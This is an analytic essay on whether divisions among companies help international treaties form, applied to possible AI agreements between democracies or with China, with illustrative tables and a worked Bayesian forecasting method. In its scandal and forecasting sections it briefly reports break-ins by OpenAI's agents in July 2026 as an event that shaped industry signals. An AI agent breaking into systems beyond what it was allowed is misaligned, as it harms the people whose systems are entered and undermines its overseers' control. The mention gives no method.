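In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the text would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making it easier to verify compliance. In the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he denied that drug companies' lobbying had decided the matter. An official would be unlikely to admit that it had, but the Defense Department and the CIA had secret research of their own to protect, so the government might have rejected the protocol anyway. The industry's resistance was also not total, since the Washington think tank CSIS later recruited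 more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to design trial inspections.

Chemical companies were largely united in favour of one treaty and drug companies were largely united against the other, so neither outcome depended on a division within the industry. Negotiators who want AI companies' support may therefore gain more by changing the terms than by waiting for the companies to split.

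Like drug companies, AI labs have valuable secrets to protect. Their model weights are easy to copy, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. But Anthropic has promised outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same. PhRMA offered nothing comparable. The labs may be more willing because they are admitting independent evaluators rather than foreign officials. An international inspectorate might include Chinese government employees, and American labs already accuse Chinese companies of copying their models. Managed access could help here too if inspectors watched a lab run agreed tests but never handled the weights.

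### A club or an agreement with China

In his June essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their rules on dangerous models and defend each other against attacks. He wants joining to become steadily more attractive and staying out less so, and hopes the whole world will eventually join.

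The chemical treaty used its trade limits in a similar way, but it was open to every country. Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. If so, China could not join without changing how it governs, so the limits would punish it without giving it a realistic way to end them. Altman's forum would be closer to the chemical treaty if it admitted any country that accepted the tests.

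Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. By that account, the most valuable thing the United States could offer China is more chips, but Anthropic opposes supplying them.

Closed-model labs also want restrictions on Chinese open models and large-scale distillation, and they would gain more from an agreement that included either. But Chinese companies lead in open weights, and their government defends distillation as a standard technique. Those terms would require China to give up two of its best ways of competing, in addition to accepting tests. If negotiators dropped these terms, American labs would still benefit from tests that applied to their Chinese competitors, but they would have less reason to lobby hard for the treaty.

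Negotiators of the chemical treaty also had to deal with the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, formed in 1985, that coordinated export controls on chemicals that could be used in weapons. In the last stage of the talks, several countries held up agreement on the text by demanding that the group disband. They dropped their objection after the Australian ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, promised in August 1992 that the group would review its controls, with the aim of removing them for treaty members that complied.

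But the group continued to restrict exports to treaty members that it suspected of cheating. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it required the president to report every year that the group was still effective. If the United States promised to relax its chip controls after China signed an agreement, Chinese negotiators might remember this, and they would have good reason to ask for the chips first.

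The division between closed-model labs and open-weight developers mostly favours a club of countries that excludes China, because many of the companies it would burden are Chinese and would have no vote in it. The dispute over chip exports could help an agreement that includes China, but only if it let Nvidia sell registered chips there. Even then, Chinese demand is uncertain because the government has already told companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

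The division over pacing most clearly favours an agreement with China, because a club without China would leave Chinese labs free to race. The American labs that want to limit the pace of AI development could support a club that tested models or shared chips, but they would have much less reason to support one that imposed such a limit on its members.

### How influence changes the result

An invented example shows how the choice between a club and an agreement with China depends on which companies have the most influence. Under the club, allied governments test powerful models, keep advanced chips out of China and restrict Chinese open models in their own markets. Under the agreement with China, the United States and China require the same tests, models that pass can be sold in both countries, and the United States lets China buy more chips.

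The table scores each group of Western companies from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support). The last three columns give each group's share of the industry's total influence under three assumptions. All the figures are illustrative guesses.

| Group | Club | With China | Equal influence | Labs dominate | Chipmakers dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model labs | +3 | 0 | 20% | 60% | 10% |
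| Open-weight developers | 0 | −1 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Cloud providers | −1 | +1 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chipmakers | −3 | +2 | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Firms that only use AI | −2 | +1 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Average support for the club** | | | **−0.6** | **+1.2** | **−1.8** |
| **Average support for the agreement with China** | | | **+0.6** | **+0.3** | **+1.3** |

Each average multiplies the groups' scores by their influence and adds up the results. When the labs dominate, support for the club is

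*0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × (0 − 1 − 3 − 2) = 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2*

The labs are neutral about the agreement with China because they would gain from tests on their Chinese competitors but lose if those competitors could buy more chips. Western open-weight developers are neutral about the club because it would burden them with tests but remove their strongest competitors.

The agreement with China has more support than the club when all groups have equal influence or when chipmakers dominate. The club has more support only if the labs have more than about 43 per cent of the total influence and the other groups share the rest equally.

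The record of 2025 and 2026 doesn't suggest that the labs have much influence. Anthropic wanted the GAIN AI Act passed and the three leading labs wanted a slowdown, but neither happened. But the new chip rules hurt Nvidia, so chipmakers do not dominate either.

An average may also not show that one group can block an agreement. If chipmakers had an ally who could stop the club in the Senate, their score of −3 would matter more than everyone else's support. The table also gives no influence to the Chinese government, which could refuse the second design even if every American company wanted it.

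### What could play the part of DuPont's substitutes

DuPont estimated that CFC substitutes were about five years away, which made a treaty look practicable. The prospect of selling them also gave DuPont, a powerful company, a reason to want a treaty. An equivalent in AI would have to make an agreement look practicable and give a powerful company a reason to want it.

The closest AI equivalent to a new refrigerant is a chip that can prove where it is and what it is computing. A treaty could require such chips for large training runs, and data centres would have to replace some of their older chips. If the hypothetical chipmaker that lost $1 billion a year from location checks sold 100,000 replacements at a profit of $20,000 each, it would earn $2 billion, enough to cover two years of those losses. But a chip that reports its owner's activity is harder to sell than a new refrigerant, and Chinese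 officials might trust only chips designed in China.

A testing rule would threaten the business of open-weight developers such as Meta and Moonshot unless their safeguards kept working after other people altered a model. With such safeguards, they might support the rule to shut out less careful competitors. But the signatories of the open-weights letter did not offer a technical way to build them.

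Amodei would let the government authorise private organisations to evaluate models. These organisations could sell their tests and would profit from a treaty that required testing, much as filter-makers profit from rules on smoke. They would probably be weak allies at first, like the renewable energy companies in the climate talks, because they would have little money or influence until testing was required.

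A speed limit on AI development would leave labs with no obvious substitute to sell, because they sell faster progress. A lab that slowed down could still earn money from its existing models, and an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would let customers keep using them. But that income would last only if its competitors slowed down too, because otherwise cheaper open models would soon catch up with its own.

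## How much a division should move a forecast

A forecaster who sees AI companies disagree over a proposed agreement has to decide how far to raise the estimate of its chances. Business conflict theory holds that a division helps to cause an agreement, but a division could be a good predictor even if it caused nothing, just as people carrying umbrellas can be a sign of rain because they have seen the weather report. A division is a leading indicator, meaning an observable event that tends to come before the outcome, only if it appears early enough and is more common before agreements than before failures.

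### What the statistical studies measured

Bernhagen (2008), in *Business and International Environmental Agreements*, examined why some of 35 advanced industrial democracies ratified and complied with environmental agreements more than others. He compared three possible sources of business power: how well firms were organised, the privileged position that structuralists emphasise, and firms' information advantage over officials.

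*Business and International Environmental Agreements* found that information best explained business influence. Countries more exposed to international trade tended to join fewer agreements, but a strong environmental movement could offset this by giving politicians another account of the costs and benefits. Compliance also improved when environmental groups provided independent information, and in countries where government, employers and unions routinely settle policy together.

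The result fits the ozone case, in which officials learned from DuPont that substitutes were feasible. But Bernhagen measured how powerful business was in each country, not whether firms disagreed with each other. He also studied what governments did with existing treaties, so he could not test whether a split between firms helps to produce a new one.

Most later research has the second limit too. In *The Participation Dilemma*, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa surveyed studies of ratification, including their own study of 258 agreements. In the latter, they found that lobbying by environmental groups made ratification more likely, while lobbying by industry had no statistically significant effect. They suggest that companies prefer to focus on how governments implement a treaty. Companies may also have weakened the text beforehand, leaving little in it to oppose. If industry's opposition barely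 predicts ratification, a split in that opposition probably doesn't either. But many of the 258 agreements are regional ones that probably mattered to few large companies, and Kyoto's fate in the Senate suggests that the average may not apply to a treaty that threatens a major industry.

Other facts predict ratification better than divisions within industry do. Democracies ratify more environmental treaties than autocracies, and rich countries more than poor ones. A constitution that requires a supermajority in parliament lowers the chance of ratification. Bellelli and colleagues estimate that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours ratify.

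The political scientists Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith studied what companies say they want. In 2020 the European Commission invited comments on its plans for what became the AI Act and received 1,216. The researchers excluded responses from private citizens, organisations outside the European Union and anonymous respondents. That left 505, of which 201 came from companies and business associations. Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and clear liability rules, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The table shows the average ratings that the researchers' regression models predict for each group.

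| Respondents | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted the loosest rules but still rated mandatory requirements as important. Their ratings were slightly lower in countries with a strong commercial AI sector (about 4.1) than in those with the weakest (4.4). Technology companies averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

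An average can hide the kind of division that matters here. If half the technology companies had answered 5 and the other half 3.12, they would also have averaged 4.06. The study covers a single law, so it offers no comparison between a divided industry and a united one. Ticking a box in favour of human oversight also commits a company to nothing. In June 2023, when the European Parliament had an actual text, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for looser rules.

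### Cases chosen because they succeeded

Scholars have studied the Montreal Protocol closely because it worked. The ratification studies have a similar bias, since they begin with texts that governments agreed on and so leave out treaties that failed in negotiation.

Imagine 100 attempts to negotiate a treaty, of which 10 succeeded. In 8 of the 10, the industry was divided. How strongly this supports the theory depends on the other 90. If the industry was also divided in 60 of those, a split is almost as common before failure as before success. If it was divided in only 24, a split is a useful signal. Someone who read only about the 10 successes could not tell which was true.

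Divided industries that ended up with no rule are easy to find. The American climate bill of 2009 and the GAIN AI Act both failed despite support from large companies.

### Companies that change sides late

Some companies split from their industry only when an agreement looks likely or already exists, like the five that left the Global Climate Coalition after Kyoto. Other splits come before the decision but too late to be useful for forecasting. For example, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California transparency bill, less than a week before the legislature's final vote in September 2025.

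Late conversions can still be informative. Companies pay lobbyists to find out what governments intend, and hedgers act on what they learn. If a firm that had fought a treaty for years asked for an exemption instead, it might know something that wasn't yet public. The forecaster would then treat the request as evidence of what the government intends, not as a cause of its decision. This only works when the firm knows more than the public does, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown was well known by the autumn of 2026.

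Anyone testing the theory should therefore record each company's position on a fixed date, such as the day governments agree to start negotiating, and ignore later changes of position.

### One event behind both

A scandal or a threatened law can both divide an industry and push governments towards an agreement. In the following invented example, the division itself has no effect on governments.

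| | No scandal | Scandal |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the industry splits | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of an agreement, with or without a split | 5% | 30% |

Overall, governments reach an agreement 10 per cent of the time. They reach one 17.5 per cent of the time when the industry splits and 6.5 per cent of the time when it stays united. A forecaster who has already heard about the scandal should put the chance at 30 per cent whether or not the industry splits. A researcher who did not know about the scandals might mistakenly conclude that a split nearly triples the chance of an agreement.

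In AI, the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have been such an event, and the congressional elections that November could be another for 2027. The Democrats won both houses, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although AI does not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If several companies now endorse regulation and Congress then passes a law, the election may explain both.

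### Three state bills

American state laws offer a small test within AI, because many of the same companies took positions on three related bills.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety procedures before training and let the state sue them over serious harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of the state, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Meta and Google made similar arguments, and more than 130 start-up founders joined the investor Y Combinator in warning that vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters (2024). Developers also had a financial interest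 in avoiding lawsuits.

Companies were also divided internally. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that staff of leading developers had signed a statement supporting the bill, which OpenAI opposed. R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill* describes a letter in which trade associations and allied groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked for a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses.

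Even counting the supporters is difficult. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had helped secure amendments that protected developers from punishment unless a model harmed the public, but that its letter to Newsom explicitly neither supported nor opposed the final bill. Axios counted Anthropic as a cautious supporter. Musk endorsed the bill more clearly, though he called it a "tough call". He said the state should regulate AI like any other technology that might endanger the public. The bill would have applied to his company xAI and to its larger competitors.

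SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, was much less demanding. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The leading labs already published safety plans, so the law required little change from them. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy the state by meeting federal or European commitments instead, which would have saved it from following several sets of rules. Some trade groups opposed the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

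New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That November, a political committee with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz named one of the bill's authors, Alex Bores, as its first target. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it, while asking for a federal law.

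| Bill | Main burden on developers | Industry before the governor decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety procedures and lawsuits over serious harm | Divided | Veto |
| SB 53 | Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Divided | Law |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with larger fines until the final amendments | Divided | Law |

The industry was divided over all three bills, so division cannot explain why one failed and two passed. The bills' contents explain the difference better, because both governors accepted disclosure rules, while Newsom rejected a bill that exposed developers to much greater costs. This is evidence against using a split to forecast a strict treaty, but the sample is very small and the bills influenced each other. Wiener learned from the veto what Newsom would not sign, and New York borrowed from California's law. The industry was not united in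 any of the three cases, so the comparison cannot show whether SB 53 would have failed if Anthropic had opposed it too.

### What a signal costs the company

A company's public position is better evidence of what it believes if the company sacrifices something by taking it, because a company that doesn't mean it has a reason to stay quiet. The table ranks five signals by how much the company sacrifices, from least to most.

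| Signal | Cost to the company | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Almost none | Praise for Amodei's September essay | The company can support the aim and oppose every bill |
| Signed letter | Embarrassment if it changes its mind | The open-weights letter | Vague wording attracts signatures |
| Leaving a trade association | Allies on other issues | Exits from the Global Climate Coalition | The dispute may already be over |
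| Funding opposing election campaigns | Millions of dollars, and enemies in office | The AI committees of 2026 | The donors may want something other than a treaty |
| Accepting a binding rule early | Sales or freedom that competitors keep | Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators comes closest, but Anthropic can withdraw it | The company may already meet the rule |

The ranking is rough, because leaving a trade association may be harder for a small company than spending $20 million is for a rich one.

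Campaign spending in 2026 is the most expensive evidence so far that the AI industry is divided. Most of the money went through super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The network Leading the Future wanted a single set of light national rules that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that committees on its side aimed to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards.

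Many of the largest donors were individuals. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. NOTUS (2026) also names the firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity as donors. Brockman's gift is good evidence of what OpenAI's president wants, but OpenAI's position may differ, especially since the company endorsed some regulation the same year.

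Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic (2026) says that the group cannot use either of its two donations to influence an election, and that they were meant to draw attention to an urgent policy debate. But money for public education may free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's announcement also calls for tighter chip export controls and action against distillation, both of which would burden its competitors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network. Anthropic's employees have a separate committee that can give directly to candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

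The two networks' biggest fight was over Bores, who ran in a June Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the only race up to then in which the two networks had opposed each other.

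Afterwards the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI committees, $27.9 million of it from the side that wanted light regulation and $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics of the industry. Stan cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

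The number of races won is a poor measure of what industry campaign spending achieves. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

The spending has two weaknesses as evidence for a treaty forecast. The networks were fighting over state and federal law, and a company can want a strict American law without wanting an agreement with China. The sums were also small for the companies involved. Anthropic's $40 million is 0.4 per cent of the $10 billion that Nvidia alone had agreed it might invest in the lab.

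The money spent against regulation may be the more informative part, because donors rarely spend large sums to stop something they consider impossible. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS.

### From a signal to a probability

Bayes' rule turns a judgement about a signal into a change in a forecast. The signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if an agreement is coming than if it is not. The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

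*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 per cent chance that governments will reach a particular agreement within five years, or odds of 1 to 9. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 1.2 to 9, and the probability to 1.2 ÷ 10.2, or about 12 per cent. A signal with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, and the probability to 25 per cent.

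The 100 imaginary negotiations give the same two ratios. If the industry was divided in 8 of the 10 successes and 60 of the 90 failures, the ratio is 80 per cent divided by 67 per cent, or 1.2. If it was divided in 8 of the successes but only 24 of the failures, the ratio is 80 per cent divided by 27 per cent, or 3.

| | Agreement | No agreement | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Splits common among failures** | | | |
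| Industry divided | 8 | 60 | 11.8% |
| Industry united | 2 | 30 | 6.3% |
| **Splits rare among failures** | | | |
| Industry divided | 8 | 24 | 25.0% |
| Industry united | 2 | 66 | 2.9% |

In the first case, finding the industry united against a treaty should lower the forecast from 10 to about 6 per cent, while finding it divided should raise it by less than 2 percentage points. This larger effect of unity fits business conflict theory, whose firmest claim is about united industries.

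No data set supplies these ratios for AI, so a forecaster has to choose them by judgement. Statements and letters probably warrant a ratio of about 1.2, because companies produce them whether or not governments are close to an agreement. A large company's acceptance of a costly international rule before its competitors might warrant a ratio of 3, though the agreement would still be three times as likely to fail as to succeed.

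The easiest mistake is to multiply the likelihood ratios of signals that have the same source. Three independent signals with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, which would raise a forecast from 10 to 75 per cent. But if three companies make the same announcement because the White House asked them to, the forecaster has received only one signal, and the forecast should rise only to 25 per cent.

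Signals often partly overlap. The ratio for a second signal should then compare how likely it was, *given the first*, if an agreement were coming and if not. Suppose that once one lab has endorsed a treaty, a second would follow 90 per cent of the time if an agreement were coming and 75 per cent of the time if not. The second endorsement then has a ratio of 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2, even if its ratio would have been 3 on its own. Together, the two endorsements have a ratio of 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, which raises the forecast from 10 per cent to about 29 per cent. Treating them as independent and multiplying 3 by 3 would have raised it to 50 per cent.

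The employees' letter of July 2026, Altman's remarks about pacing and the labs' support for Amodei's essay overlap in this way. All three followed the same break-ins, and some of the same people were involved in more than one. A forecaster who counted five such signals at 1.2 each would raise the estimate from 10 to about 22 per cent, mostly by counting the break-ins repeatedly. A request from Nvidia to sell registered chips under a treaty would add more, because Nvidia's motive would be chip sales in China, not the events of July.
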